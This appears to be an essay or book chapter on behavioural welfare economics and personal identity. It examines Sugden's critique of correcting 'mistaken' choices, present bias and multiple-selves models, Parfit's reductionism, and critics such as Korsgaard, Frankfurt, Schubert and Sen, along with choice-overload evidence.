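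The comparison with languages seems to give the rate of return too much weight, because Norma can spend only the dollars she receives. If she expected $17.20 and receives $20.40, she was wrong about something that matters to her, and an interviewer could have found this out by asking. Sugden's objection is stronger if Norma had no figure in mind and only felt that 2 per cent sounded small.

Norma can misjudge the lump sum too. If she refuses to pay $16 for $20.40 in 36 days, she turns down a rate of growth that would multiply her money more than tenfold in a year. She might well pay more if someone pointed this out. Ambuehl and colleagues accept that other errors may affect how people value the lump sum, and would leave those errors to separate remedies. But then $15 is what Norma would pay if she understood only one thing about the investment, rather than the investment as a whole.

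### The inner rational agent

Sugden's broader criticism builds on *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016). He argues that behavioural economists implicitly picture a rational agent inside each person, who deals with the world through an error-prone psychological shell. On this view, removing the shell would reveal coherent preferences, but Sugden objects that economists have never described the reasoning by which the inner agent would reach them. Suppose a customer takes cake when it is at eye level and fruit when the fruit is there. Psychologists can explain both choices by the fact that her attention goes to what is in front of her, and calling one of the choices correct adds nothing to that explanation.

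In his 2018 book, Sugden also imagines a SuperReasoner, who has perfect information, reasoning and willpower. Thoma explains Sugden's argument that even she might choose a snack by its position on the shelf. She knows exactly how healthy, tasty and expensive each snack is, but logic doesn't determine how much taste she should give up for health, so her choice may depend, like anyone else's, on what she happens to notice.

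This is a good argument against the belief that everyone has one coherent underlying ranking, but a weaker one against the idea that people make errors. A psychologist might use the same theory of memory to explain why one pupil gets a sum right and another gets it wrong, but the second pupil's answer would still be wrong. To say that Norma chose the wrong box, an economist needs to know what was in the boxes and which fruit she likes, but does not need to assume that there is an agent inside her.

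Bernheim (2021), in *In defense of behavioral welfare economics*, answers Sugden along these lines. He says that his concept of a mistake covers errors of fact and logic but not direct judgements, and that he doesn't assume people's error-free choices will be consistent. Sugden replies that the method still relies on latent reasoning, namely the correct reasoning that would have led Norma to the red box. It does, but that reasoning consists only of working out which box contains the fruit she wants.

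Thoma agrees with much of Sugden's criticism but still defends Bernheim. She sees a dilemma for anyone who measures welfare by latent preferences. If latent preferences are real mental states, then people who choose inconsistently are always acting against their own better judgement, which is hard to believe. If they are only the preferences a person would have in better circumstances, they may have little to do with that person. For example, someone might have no wish to read if she already knew everything, but that doesn't help us decide whether she should read now.

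Thoma's solution is to start from people's desires about particular features of their options. A cafeteria customer may want her snack to be healthy, tasty and cheap without having ranked all the snacks on sale. Suppose she is a vegetarian with a sweet tooth and avoids a mince pie because she thinks it contains meat. She has made a mistake by the standard of her own desires. But if she takes the tasty, expensive snack from one shelf and the cheap, bland one from another, each choice may be an acceptable way of balancing what she wants. Thoma would leave open which is better for the customer, and would put the burden of proof on anyone who claimed to know.

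Sugden objects that desires may shift with the situation as much as choices do. A customer who has just seen a poster about heart disease may care more about her health than she did ten minutes earlier. But Bernheim accepts that even direct judgements can depend on context. If they do, his method will give fewer verdicts, but still none where the customer's own choices conflict. And a customer who thinks a mince pie contains meat is still mistaken, however her desires shift. Thoma's own remaining doubt is more troubling. She asks why, if liberals defer to people who are wrong about what is good for them, they should stop deferring when people are wrong about how to get it.

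Sunstein's answer, in Sugden's paraphrase, is that some errors are so obvious and so harmful that policy-makers need not wait for a definition of error. That seems right about a misread menu, but it doesn't help with Norma's investment, because Sugden and the experimenters have looked carefully at the same two answers and can't agree that either is wrong.

Roberto Fumagalli (2022), in *Preferences versus opportunities*, argues that economists can say when a preference counts as informed without saying what mental process produced it. He adds that Sugden's alternative often gives no answer either. The criterion in Sugden's 2018 book ranks one opportunity set above another only if the first contains everything in the second and something more. Many policies remove some options and add others, so the criterion can't rank the opportunity sets before and after them.

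More recently, in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, Fumagalli (2025) defends informed preferences, which a person can form from accurate information and careful judgement, and which may be partly inconsistent. He has given up the most ambitious version of the view, which relies on the ideal preferences she would have with complete information and unlimited mental ability. How much information she needs can vary with the person and the choice. This is much more realistic, but somebody has to decide how much is enough, and an official who dislikes a choice can always say that the chooser should have known more.

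### Must people accept that they erred?

Fuel-economy mandates make this problem harder because, unlike moving cake to a lower shelf, they can restrict people's options. Manufacturers must meet an average standard across the vehicles they sell, which can make inefficient cars more expensive or harder to find. One reason for such laws is pollution, which harms other people whether or not buyers make mistakes. But US regulators have also counted drivers' fuel savings as a large part of the benefit. Buyers could have had those savings anyway by choosing a more efficient car, so regulators need to explain why buyers didn't choose one.

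Perhaps they got the sums wrong. Americans usually see fuel economy in miles per gallon, which can mislead people much as an interest rate can. Over 10,000 miles, going from 20 to 25 miles per gallon saves 100 gallons, while going from 40 to 50 saves only 50. A buyer might turn down a 25-mile-per-gallon car because it costs $1,500 more than an otherwise identical one that does 20. If she drives 10,000 miles a year and petrol costs $4 a gallon, the more efficient car would save her $400 a year and pay for itself in under four years. If she thought it would save only $100 a year, she made the same kind of mistake as Norma did with the boxes. Her neighbour may buy the less efficient car knowing the true figure, because he plans to move abroad in a year or needs the $1,500 now, but the two purchases would look the same in the sales records.

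It would be too strict to require the buyer to admit her mistake before anyone may correct her, because Norma can't admit hers until someone opens the box. On Bernheim's test, it is enough that the buyer would have chosen differently if she had understood. But that is a prediction about her, and we can easily check it by telling her about the $400 and seeing what she does.

In *Are Consumers Poorly Informed about Fuel Economy?* (2019), Hunt Allcott and Christopher Knittel report two experiments in which they gave fuel-cost information to people shopping for new vehicles. They found no effect on the average fuel economy of the vehicles those people bought. This is evidence against the claim that ignorance explains most purchases of inefficient cars. Buyers might still care too little about later costs, but a supporter of a fuel-economy mandate has to show that this is an error and not just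 a preference for having money now.

The neighbour was not mistaken, even if most buyers were. Fumagalli thinks a policy can be justified if it satisfies most people's preferences without significantly harming the rest. That may be a good reason for a mandate, but the neighbour can't recognise it as serving him "as judged by himself". He pays more for his car so that other people don't make a mistake. On Sugden's approach, the citizens are the people to persuade. Drivers who know they are bad at such sums might vote for the mandate, and the neighbour would be entitled to ask why a clearer label wouldn't be enough.

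### Error and variation

How people respond when they learn that their choices are inconsistent is better evidence of whether they made a mistake than the inconsistency itself. Fumagalli cites an experiment by Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck, *When Choices Are Mistakes* (2022), in which subjects first said which rules of consistency they wanted their decisions to follow. They then chose between lotteries and could reconsider any choices that broke a rule they had accepted. Many changed their choices to fit the rule. These subjects' first choices were mistakes by their own standards, so it would be odd to defend those choices on their behalf.

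Not every inconsistency is an error. Some people want their choices between lotteries to be consistent but don't care whether their choices of dinner are. Someone may also change an answer only because being asked again suggests it was wrong. If she would change it back if someone worded the question differently, the second answer is no more authoritative than the first.

When Norma learns what is in the yellow box, she stops wanting it, and she will keep refusing it no matter how anyone arranges the boxes. Jane already knows that she asked for pasta, and she still wants chicken. Alan's case is less clear. If someone told him that his social security number had influenced the price he asked for listening to the noise, he might well wish that it hadn't. An adviser could reasonably give him the chance to name another price, but would have no grounds for choosing one for him.

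## Whether there is one chooser over time

If Alan names a new price once he knows what influenced the old one, most people would treat the new price as his own correction, because they assume that one person named both. Economists who use multiple-selves models set that assumption aside, and some philosophers doubt that a person's distant future is as fully hers as she supposes. We can judge the economists' models by how well they explain behaviour and whether they help us evaluate that behaviour. The philosophers are making a claim about what a person is, which would matter even to someone whose preferences never conflicted.

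### Rival selves

The economist Thomas Schelling wrote about people who act as if two selves took turns in command. In one example from his *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command* (1982), a traveller knows he will want to watch the late film, so he asks for a hotel room without a television and would pay extra for it. In the morning he wants to prevent what he will want at night. Another traveller looks forward to the film and makes sure her room has a television. Her wishes also change during the day, but she never objects to what she will want later.

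Most of Sugden's examples resemble the case of the woman who wants the film. Sugden did nothing on Friday to stop himself from going to the coast on Saturday, and Jane did not order pasta to defeat a later wish for chicken. Joe is a harder case because in each mood he would, if he could, restrict what he does in the other.

In *An Economic Theory of Self-Control* (1981), Richard Thaler and Hersh Shefrin called the two sides a far-sighted planner and a short-sighted doer. Behavioural economists have since drawn similar contrasts between cold and hot states of mind and between slow and fast thinking. They usually give authority to the far-sighted side, as Mitrouchev and Buonomo point out in *Identity, ethics and behavioural welfare economics* (2023).

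A model of present bias produces the same conflict without two selves. Suppose a woman gives full weight to money she receives today and a weight of 0.6 to money she receives at any later time. Someone offers her £10 today or £15 in a week. She compares 10 with 0.6 × 15 = 9 and takes the £10. If she hears about the offer a week ahead, she chooses between £10 in one week and £15 in two. Both payments are in the future, so she compares 0.6 × 10 = 6 with 9 and plans to wait. When the week is over, she compares 10 with 9 again and takes the £10.

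She applied the same rule both times. Her answer changed only because the £10 moved from "later" to "today", and with any weight above two thirds she would have waited in both cases. Calling her a planner when she first hears of the offer and a doer a week later gives no reason to prefer one answer. A week ahead, locking in the £15 is worth 9 − 6 = 3 to her, so the model predicts that she would immediately pay up to £3 to anyone who could hold her to that choice. Sugden's responsible agent would pay nothing. Bernheim has complained that the term "present bias" implies that the patient plan is the correct one.

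### Which side to take

Anyone who wants to help her has to decide which self deserves priority, and why. This is the question in the title of Daniel Read's *Which side are you on?* (2006).

Schelling explored this question with a scene from an old film of *Moby Dick*. A whale has severed Captain Ahab's leg, and the ship's blacksmith is about to close the wound with a red-hot iron. Ahab knows exactly what is at stake and begs the sailors to prevent it, but three of them hold him down. Schelling first thought this an easy case, because in Ahab's place he would have thanked the sailors afterwards. He then noticed that if they had hurt somebody else to save his life, his thanks would not have shown that they did right. He also found that he could not weigh an hour of agony against years of life, whether they belonged to one person or to two. He sided with the Ahab who wanted to live, but admitted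 that he had not reached this view by measuring one Ahab's interests against the other's.

Schelling also doubted that outsiders are neutral. People who discuss whether to drag a sleeper out of bed are themselves awake, and they have their own reasons to want others sober and punctual.

The philosopher Jon Elster observed that one self usually plans ahead and tries to limit the other, which thinks only about the present episode, and he took this as a reason to call the planning self the authentic one. His test gives the expected answer about the traveller who avoids the television. But a woman with anorexia may plan carefully against her own hunger, and few people would say that her plan should prevail.

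Mitrouchev and Buonomo consider some simpler rules. If the present self has authority, the woman with the weight of 0.6 should take her £10, and if the earliest preference has authority, she should wait for the £15. If each day gets one vote, waiting wins by seven to one, because she prefers the £10 only on the day she can have it. But it is hard to see why days should have equal votes. Sunstein, whom they quote, observes that a doer's choice may turn out to be one of the best experiences of her life, even if she would have chosen otherwise in advance. Mitrouchev and Buonomo find all these rules arbitrary, which seems right as long as an outsider has to pick one.

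American law, as Schelling described it, mostly does not choose between a person's earlier and later selves. A guest at a weight-loss camp cannot authorise the managers to keep him there when he later asks to leave. He can make a binding promise to somebody else but not to himself. In practice this favours whichever self is speaking, sometimes after a compulsory delay, and it comes close to Sugden's view that one person may change his mind. It would be hard for the law to do much else, because the planner and the doer share a bank account and charging the doer for the lost £5 would charge the planner too.

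### Parfit's argument

Schelling said only that people behave *as if* they had rival selves. The philosopher Derek Parfit had a deeper doubt about the unity of a life. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he defended reductionism about personal identity, the view that a person's persistence consists only in physical and psychological connections, some of which come in degrees. No soul or other separate entity makes her the same person over time.

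Parfit distinguished psychological connectedness from psychological continuity. Connectedness consists of direct links, such as remembering an experience, carrying out an earlier intention or keeping a character trait. Continuity requires only overlapping chains of such links, with each day strongly connected to the next. A man of 60 who remembers little of being 20, and shares few of the aims he had then, is still continuous with his younger self but only weakly connected to him.

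Parfit suggests that where connections are weak, people may speak of an earlier or a later self. He compares this way of speaking to dividing English history into medieval and Tudor England, and warns against taking it too literally. These selves are very different from Schelling's. The traveller's evening self returns every night, with almost all the memories and character of his morning self. An earlier self in Parfit's sense fades over decades and does not come back, and it may never have disagreed with the later self about anything.

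Parfit's case for treating great imprudence as a moral wrong runs roughly as follows.

1. A person's identity over time consists in nothing more than physical and psychological connections.
2. What gives her reason for special concern about her future is not identity itself but connectedness and continuity.
3. Connectedness is usually much weaker over forty years than over one. She can therefore care less about herself in forty years without being irrational.
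4. So great imprudence is not always irrational. It still deserves criticism, and the criticism should be that she ought not to do to her future self what it would be wrong to do to other people.
5. Other people have a stronger claim to prevent serious wrongdoing than to prevent irrational behaviour, even when preventing it requires coercion.

Parfit supports the second step by imagining that he divides into two people, each with all his memories and his character. He cannot be both of them, but he thinks his relation to each would be about as good as ordinary survival. If so, identity is not what matters. A possible objection to the third step is that every part of a person's future is equally hers. Parfit replies that a man's distant cousins are, in one sense, as much his relatives as his children are, but they could not demand equal shares of his estate on that basis.

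His main example is a boy who starts to smoke, knowing but hardly caring that he may suffer greatly fifty years later. The boy treats his older self much as he might treat a friend's elderly parents. His older self cannot vote or defend himself, because he does not exist yet.

### Where the argument would allow intervention

Parfit's argument would support stopping the boy from buying cigarettes, and perhaps making young workers save for old age. It would not support interfering with Jane's dinner or Joe's £2, since the harm is far too small. Nor does it excuse the woman who takes £10 today. Parfit thinks a person is not much more closely connected to herself tomorrow than to herself next month. But a weight of 0.6 reduces the value of money by 40 per cent if it comes any later than today, with no further reduction for longer delays. Fading connectedness might excuse her for neglecting her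 old age, but it can't explain why next week should count for so much less than today.

The uninsured motorcyclist raises another difficulty. He might crash next week, when he will be almost exactly the man who refused the insurance, so his choice is much less like harming someone else than the smoker's is, though the injury is just as bad. Parfit could appeal to an impartial principle against making outcomes worse, one of two moral grounds he offers. (The other is a special obligation to one's future self, like those people have to their children or pupils.) But the motorcyclist's choice would be wrong under the impartial principle whatever the truth about personal identity, so reductionism would add little to the case for compulsory insurance.

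The last step also needs more support. Parfit says that it cannot be wrong, and is often a duty, to prevent others from doing what is seriously wrong. Many people think betraying a spouse is seriously wrong but would not want the police to prevent it. Parfit accepts that people do better to learn from their own mistakes, and that outsiders find it harder to tell what is a mistake. He also limits his claim to great harm that a person imposes on herself for no good reason. A climber who risks losing her toes at 25 has a reason, and may still be proud of the climb at 60.

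*Moral Choices for Our Future Selves* (Viganò 2023) makes a more limited proposal. It treats present and future selves as agents with equal moral standing, although the present self has all the power when it decides. The present self does not know what the later one will value, but it knows that the later self will need goods such as health, education, income and basic liberties to pursue any values at all. It therefore has a duty to protect these. For example, a young athlete may devote herself to her sport, but she should also get an education that would let her do something else. Other moral considerations can override this duty.

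Sugden should find much of this attractive, because the later self gets opportunities and nobody has to guess her tastes. But to get these opportunities, the athlete must give up hours of training that she wants now. Viganò's argument gives her a reason to study, but Viganò would need a further argument to show that anyone may make her study.

### The Russian's promise

Parfit's best-known example of a later self concerns a young Russian in the nineteenth century who will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants. Because he knows that his ideals may fade, he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and can be revoked only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise not to consent, even if he later asks her to. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think of him as having ceased to exist. In middle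 age he does lose them, and he asks her to consent to revoking the document.

Normally, the person who receives a promise can release the one who made it. Parfit allows an exception for someone whose judgement is clouded, such as a smoker who begs a friend for the cigarettes she earlier told him to withhold. But the Russian is calm and understands what he is asking. If his wife still thinks she must refuse, Parfit suggests that she sees her promise as made to the young man she married, and believes that her middle-aged husband cannot release her from it.

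Her loyalty makes sense, but we seem to side with the young socialist largely because we prefer his ideals, much as Schelling sided with the Ahab who wanted to live. Suppose instead that he had despised the peasants when he was young and had made her promise never to let him give them land. At 45 he has become generous and asks her to release him. Few people would want her to refuse out of loyalty to the man she married, although his character has changed just as much as in the original case.

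Sugden would say that the same continuing person gave the signature and made the later request, and that the earlier wish to limit the later choice has no special authority. This fits the reversed case well. In the original case, Sugden has to accept that the older man may simply drop what he cared about most when young, which shows how much a person may have to give up to be a responsible agent in Sugden's sense.

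### One life to lead

In *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency* (1989), Korsgaard answers Parfit without disputing his metaphysics. She starts with a single moment. A person has many conflicting desires at once, and the two halves of her brain might even send opposite orders to her limbs. But she has only one body to act with, so she must settle on one action. When she deliberates, she also sees herself as choosing between her desires, not waiting to find out which is strongest.

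The same practical need extends over time, because careers, friendships and most other things people care about take years. Korsgaard writes, "You are one continuing person because you have one life to lead." She compares a person to a state, which a group of citizens forms by adopting a way of resolving conflicts and making decisions, without any deeper entity underneath.

This supports Sugden's idea of a continuing person. Jane at 10:00 and Jane at 10:30 share a body, and the cook will bring only one dinner. But Korsgaard requires more of an agent than Sugden does. In her view, an agent identifies with some principle or way of choosing that gives them reasons, and the desires they have arrived at or endorsed are more truly their own than those that simply arose in them, as Jane's wish for chicken did. Korsgaard's view therefore doesn't support Sugden's claim that unconsidered preferences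 deserve the same respect as considered ones.

She also thinks it matters how a person changes. People can become very different and remain themselves if they bring about the change, but changes that others impose can break the connection. The Russian is the author of his new views if he argued himself out of socialism, but this is less clear if the comforts of a large estate wore his ideals away without his noticing.

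Korsgaard's reply is least convincing about the distant future. A boy who wants to become a doctor needs the cooperation of the 30-year-old who will practise medicine, but he may have no plan that needs the cooperation of the 65-year-old. Every action reaches some way into the future, as Korsgaard says, but not necessarily fifty years ahead, when the harm from smoking occurs in Parfit's example.

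### Responsibility without a lasting agent

Mitrouchev and Buonomo hold that someone can be responsible for a past action only if they are the same individual who performed it. They review the main accounts of what makes someone the same individual over time, including psychological and bodily ones, and find that philosophers agree on none. If they are right that this question comes first, economists can say little about whose preferences should count until philosophers settle it.

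In *Time-Slice Agency and Moral Responsibility*, the philosopher Jeff Sebo supposes for the sake of argument that a new agent takes charge of a person every few seconds, much as a new administration takes charge of the United States every four or eight years. These agents could still be responsible for one another's actions, because separate people sometimes are. A getaway driver is complicit in a shooting that someone else carried out. Someone who hands a gun to a man he should have known was dangerous deserves some blame for what follows. An heir who learns that her parents earned their money in the drug trade may have a duty to give it up. Momentary agents within one life are constantly in similar positions, since they share plans, can foresee what the others will do and benefit from the results.

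Sebo tests this on husbands who have affairs. One has always been half-consciously looking for the chance, lies about it afterwards and would do it again. He is fully responsible when he gets home. Another, on his only trip to Las Vegas, discovers a side of himself that he had no reason to expect. He confesses, apologises and makes sure it cannot happen again. Sebo thinks the second man has some excuse for saying that he was someone else at the time, although he still owes his wife an apology and amends.

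These judgements are plausible, and they suggest that we can keep everyday responsibility while being very sceptical about identity. They do less to show that people must bear the consequences of harming themselves. Suppose that Parfit's boy gives up smoking at 20 and falls ill from the smoking at 65. The older man has not smoked for 45 years, and he gained almost nothing from the boy's cigarettes. One of Sebo's grounds for liability is that we sometimes cannot punish the guilty without harming the innocent. That might excuse a judge for fining a man for something he did when young. It gives a hospital no reason to turn the 65-year-old away, because treating him lets no one escape punishment. He may have a good claim to treatment even though the choice to smoke was his.

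Parfit imagines a winner of the Nobel Peace Prize who confesses at 90 that he injured a policeman in a drunken brawl at 20, and suggests that the old man may no longer deserve to be punished. If weak connections to his earlier self can reduce what a man deserves for harming someone else, they might also reduce what he must bear for harming himself. The argument for intervening against the boy would then also support helping the man he becomes.

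### People who do not identify with their later selves

Sugden has a simpler reply to Parfit. Sugden's responsible agent identifies with her past and future actions. This is an attitude, and a reductionist can have it too, just as a Tudor king could honour a treaty that a medieval king had signed.

Mitrouchev and Buonomo object that the agent would have to make an intelligible story out of her incoherent preferences, which would require a supreme self much like the inner rational agent that Sugden rejects. Requiring such a story seems too demanding, since a person can say "I bought that" about a coat she never wears without being able to explain why she bought it.

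A more serious problem is that some people don't identify with their later selves. Suppose Mark, who is 25, can cash in his pension to pay for a year of travel, and says the man he will be at 65 is nobody to him. Sugden could answer that his theory is only for people who do identify with their later selves, but then it would give citizens no advice about Mark. Sugden could also treat the 65-year-old as an alien self, as he does when a person disavows a preference. But then Mark would be spending another person's savings, and Parfit's argument for stopping him would apply.

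A better view is that Mark will be the man of 65 whether or not he cares. The same human being will live through both ages, which Parfit does not deny, though he thinks it trivial. That fact is enough for ownership. If Mark borrows money for his trip and later claims that only a past self signed the loan, the lender can reply that Mark signed it, and Mark still owes the money even if he no longer identifies with the man who borrowed it.

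The attitude matters more for authority. Sugden defended Joe's freedom by showing that a continuing person could value being free in both moods. Mark values his freedom at 25 but is indifferent to what he will be free to do at 65, so this defence doesn't apply to him. Other citizens may still leave him alone, perhaps because they want the same freedom or distrust officials with the power to interfere. Those reasons would be their own and wouldn't depend on Mark's concern for his whole life.

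Psychologists have tested whether people who feel less connected to their later selves are also less patient. In *On Intertemporal Selfishness* (2011), Daniel Bartels and Oleg Urminsky told some graduating students that graduation would change their identities, and told others that their identities would stay much the same. Those told they would change were more likely to take a smaller reward soon instead of a larger one later. In an experiment from *Increasing Saving Behavior Through Age-Progressed Renderings of the Future Self* (2011), by Hal Hershfield and colleagues, people in virtual reality looked into a mirror and saw either their current face or an aged version of it, and then divided an imaginary $1,000 among several uses. Those who saw the older face put an average of $172 into a retirement account, compared with $80 for the others.

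The evidence is mixed. In "Time Preference and Personal Identity" (2003), Shane Frederick found no clear relation between how similar people expected to be to their future selves and how heavily they discounted future money. Even if the later results hold up, they concern what people feel and how they choose, and do not show how strongly a student of 22 is actually connected to herself at 65, or that saving $172 is wiser than saving $80. They also give a practical reason not to base liability on felt connection. If Mark owed less because he felt distant from his older self, a pension company could change what he owed by showing him a picture.

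## What a person may need before a choice counts as their own

Sugden requires little before he treats a choice as a person's own. She need not even approve of the preference behind it. Some philosophers and economists think he requires too little, including several who are as wary as he is of officials who correct people's choices. They argue that a person can have many options and still not control what she does with them.

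### Wanting to be moved by a desire

Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) gives the best-known account of what a person may need before a choice counts as their own. Frankfurt starts with first-order desires, such as a student's wish to go out tonight and her wish to finish an essay. She can also have second-order desires, which are desires about her own desires, such as a wish that she enjoyed writing essays. If she wants her wish to finish the essay to be the one that moves her tonight, she has what Frankfurt calls a second-order volition. If she then stays in and writes, she has the will she wants, but if she goes out, she can sensibly say that she acted against her own will.

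Frankfurt calls someone with no second-order volitions a wanton. Animals and very young children are wantons, and so is an adult who never cares which of his desires he acts on, however cleverly he satisfies them. Jane may have been a wanton about dinner. Unless she had a view about which desire should guide her, she did not identify, in Frankfurt's sense, with her desire for pasta at 10:00 or for chicken at 10:30.

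In "Free Agency" (1975), Gary Watson asked why a desire should have special authority just because it is about another desire. The student's wish to be studious might be as unexamined as her wish to go out, and if it needs the backing of a third desire, the third will need the backing of a fourth. Frankfurt answered that a person can end the series by committing herself decisively to a desire. But if commitment can settle the question for a desire about another desire, it is hard to see why it couldn't do so for an ordinary desire, which is where Sugden's responsible agent makes her commitment.

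Sugden rejects a condition like Frankfurt's because he thinks people can feel in control of what they do without judging their desires. He also thinks a contractarian should not tie the value of liberty to preferences about preferences. Someone who enjoys acting on impulse would have little reason to accept an arrangement in which her choices counted only after she had reflected on them.

### Limiting one's own options

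The economist Christian Schubert argues that Sugden's ideal of the responsible person fails even on contractarian terms. In a 2015 article, which prompted a reply from Sugden that year, Schubert says the responsible person is not a convincing role model because people who are unsure of their future preferences do not simply dismiss self-constraint.

Schubert questions whether self-constraint is so different from the self-command that Sugden allows. Suppose a man wants to drink less. Leaving a bottle on the table and relying on willpower tests his self-command, while locking it in a cupboard and giving the key to a neighbour looks like self-constraint. Locking the cupboard but keeping the key upstairs is somewhere in between, because he can still have a drink but must climb the stairs first.

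Sugden accepts that this is a reasonable question about private life, but he is concerned with whether the law should enforce such restrictions. For that purpose, there is a fairly clear line between keeping the key upstairs, where the man can change his mind without anyone's permission, and leaving it with the neighbour, which requires someone to decide whether she may refuse to give it back.

Schubert also thinks that people limit their options because they care about what they will become. A woman might cancel her television subscription so that she will practise the piano and perhaps come to love it. Under Sugden's criterion, cancelling gains her nothing, since she could have practised anyway. Schubert's standard, which he calls the opportunity to learn, is whether an arrangement lets people try out and learn new preferences. He thinks a continuing person cares above all that each of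 her later selves will still be able to do this. A restriction can therefore benefit her if it stops her from forming a habit that would end her interest in anything else.

Sugden answers by comparing a supermarket that sells everything you normally buy, plus some things you might like to try, with a shop that sells a few exotic products you have never tasted. Most people would do their weekly shopping at the supermarket, so the opportunity to learn can hardly replace the opportunity to get what one wants. He adds that people who try to give up cigarettes are probably thinking about lung disease, not about staying open to new tastes. Sugden also suspects that Schubert is describing how people ought to develop, not what they would ask for.

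The shopping example is a reason not to replace one criterion with the other. It does not show that learning is unimportant, and the pianist could reasonably want a standard that includes both. She can value the chance to become someone who plays an instrument without thinking that everyone ought to take one up.

### Too many jams

Another of Schubert's reasons for limiting options is that choosing from too many can be difficult or unpleasant, which psychologists call choice overload. He cites an experiment from *When Choice Is Demotivating* (2000), in which Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper set up a tasting booth in a Californian supermarket. They offered 24 jams at some hours and 6 at others.

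| Jams on display | Shoppers who passed | Stopped at the booth | Bought a jar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 242 | 145 | 4 |
| 6 | 260 | 104 | 31 |

The larger display attracted more people, but only about 3 per cent of those who stopped bought jam, compared with 30 per cent at the smaller one. Even counting people who didn't stop, passers-by were about seven times as likely to buy when there were 6 jams.

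Iyengar and Lepper's jam experiment is weaker evidence for restricting choice than it looks. Shoppers who wanted a jar had to fetch it from the ordinary shelf, which held the brand's whole range, and everyone who stopped at the booth got the same discount coupon. Both groups had the same opportunity set and differed only in how many jams they saw at the booth. In another experiment, Iyengar and Lepper did vary the options. People chose a chocolate from either 6 or 30, and those with 30 were less satisfied with the one they picked.

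Benjamin Scheibehenne, Rainer Greifeneder and Peter Todd combined the results of 50 published and unpublished experiments in *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* (2010). Across about 5,000 participants, the average effect of having more options was almost exactly zero. Sugden cites this review when he says that later research has not replicated the jam result. But the experiments differed widely, and the average could be near zero even if long lists put people off in some cases and helped them in others.

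In a later meta-analysis, *Choice Overload* (2015), Alexander Chernev, Ulf Böckenholt and Joseph Goodman tried to separate these cases using 99 results from about 7,200 people. They found that overload was more likely when options were hard to compare, the decision was difficult, or people were unsure what they wanted. It also mattered whether people were trying to make a choice or just browsing. Once they took these conditions into account, the overall effect was significant.

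Uncertainty about what one wants is the condition that matters most for Sugden, because he designed his criterion for people whose preferences are unsettled. If Chernev and colleagues are right, these people are among the most likely to struggle to choose from a long list.

Sugden also asks how choice overload could be common when Walmart and Amazon have succeeded by selling enormous ranges. A large range may succeed partly because it suits customers with different tastes, even if each would rather choose from a short list. Amazon also helps people make such a list by searching and sorting. A shopper can narrow 10,000 kettles to ten and return to the full range with one click. The evidence on overload supports giving people tools like these much more than it supports limits they cannot undo.

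### Delegating to oneself

Schubert says Sugden's responsible agent endorses her future preferences unconditionally, as though they were forces she could only observe. Sugden sees her as delegating decisions to her future self, which answers the charge that his theory leaves no room for self-improvement.

It does less to explain why she should never want to limit her later choices. People often set limits when they delegate. An employer might let an assistant book a hotel but forbid him to spend more than £150, while still thinking he is the right person to book it. Someone could likewise trust her future self with most decisions, but not with all her savings after a bad day at work.

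Sugden has conceded that his criterion may need amending for the exceptional people who want outside constraints. He suggests that such a person doubts the responsibility of her future self, though he does not call her irresponsible in the ordinary sense. But he is puzzled that critics pay so much attention to these cases and so little to people who choose inconsistently and have no wish to constrain themselves.

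Sugden's concession affects his theory as well as its use in policy. He recommends the criterion as one that each citizen can accept from her own point of view. If a citizen wants to put some of her later options out of reach, the criterion doesn't represent her interests in those matters, even if most other people are different. Sugden can't reply that she ought to become a responsible agent, because he now doubts that he should have tied that ideal to a criterion meant for everyone. The concession doesn't affect his argument about Joe and Jane, because their preferences could conflict without either of them wanting constraints. A person who likes to keep her options open can still do so coherently.

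### The ability to reflect

Other critics care less about the options people give up than about whether people can use the ones they have. In *Rationality and Freedom* (2002), the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen separates two aspects of freedom. One is a person's opportunity to achieve what she values, and the other is the process by which she achieves it, including whether she decides for herself. Someone who cares about the process might insist on speaking for herself at a meeting even though a colleague would put her case better. Sen also values people's freedom to examine and revise their preferences, whether or not they do so.

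James Buchanan, the economist whose contractarian work Sugden builds on, wrote in "Natural and Artifactual Man" (1979) that man wants liberty "to become the man he wants to become", not to maximise his utility. To become that man, a person has to imagine different lives and have some way of judging between them. Sugden has distanced himself from this essay because he objects to tying liberty to self-creation.

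Malte Dold and Mario Rizzo, who commented on Sugden's 2018 book, take a more modest view of agency than Buchanan. They use the term to mean a person's feeling that she is competent and in control, an idea they take from the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan. *Taking psychology seriously*, which draws on the same psychological research, calls Sugden's criterion a step in the right direction but argues that opportunity alone does not give people this feeling. They also need "agentic capabilities", such as the ability to weigh options and work out how a choice fits with their other aims.

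This would lead to different policies from those in *Nudge*. An official who wanted to strengthen people's agency might teach them to compare loans or make lenders describe them more clearly, without deciding which loan anyone should take. The compound interest lesson that included practice and feedback is an example of such help.

Sugden agrees that a sense of competence and control contributes to most people's well-being, but he compares it to health, which a person can consider for herself when she chooses between a well-paid job and a more interesting one. Friends or experts can give her good advice. He thinks an economist comparing markets need not do so, because opportunity gives her options for pursuing whatever matters to her, including a sense of agency. If she wants to learn something, for example, she can enrol in an evening class. Contractarian theory does not address choices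 that involve nobody else, such as whether she goes running each morning.

Sugden admits two gaps in this answer. Some people know they have self-control problems, and he says he may have been too casual in doubting how common they are. One person's opportunities can also affect other people's sense of agency. A new hypermarket might change its customers' tastes, and those tastes might then spread to neighbours who never decided to adopt them.

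The comparison with health leaves out the abilities a person needs before she can use a menu of options at all. Someone who has never learned to read a contract is legally free to compare twenty mortgages, but that freedom is of little use to her. She might not sign up for a class either, because she doesn't know what she is missing. Sugden could count education as an increase in opportunity, and this seems the best way to reconcile him with these critics. But children have to attend school, often against their wishes, so it would be awkward to defend schooling only by appealing to people's freedom to do what they want when they want it.

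Sen's condition is easier to meet than Frankfurt's. If Jane could have stopped to ask which dinner she wanted and why, she had the freedom Sen values, even if she ordered the chicken without reflecting. No one has to inspect her reasons to apply this condition, and it explains why her choice deserves more deference than a toddler's. Someone who cannot reflect on a choice, perhaps because she is delirious, still makes it, but other people have less reason to let it stand.

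### Whether most people are like this

Fumagalli doubts that many people match Sugden's description of a responsible agent. He says people frequently restrict what they can do now so that they can do more later. He also asks why economists should side with the self who acts rather than the self who plans, when planning often serves people's welfare better. He quotes Dold and Schubert's remark that Sugden's agent "stumbles through life, driven around by whichever tastes she happens to acquire".

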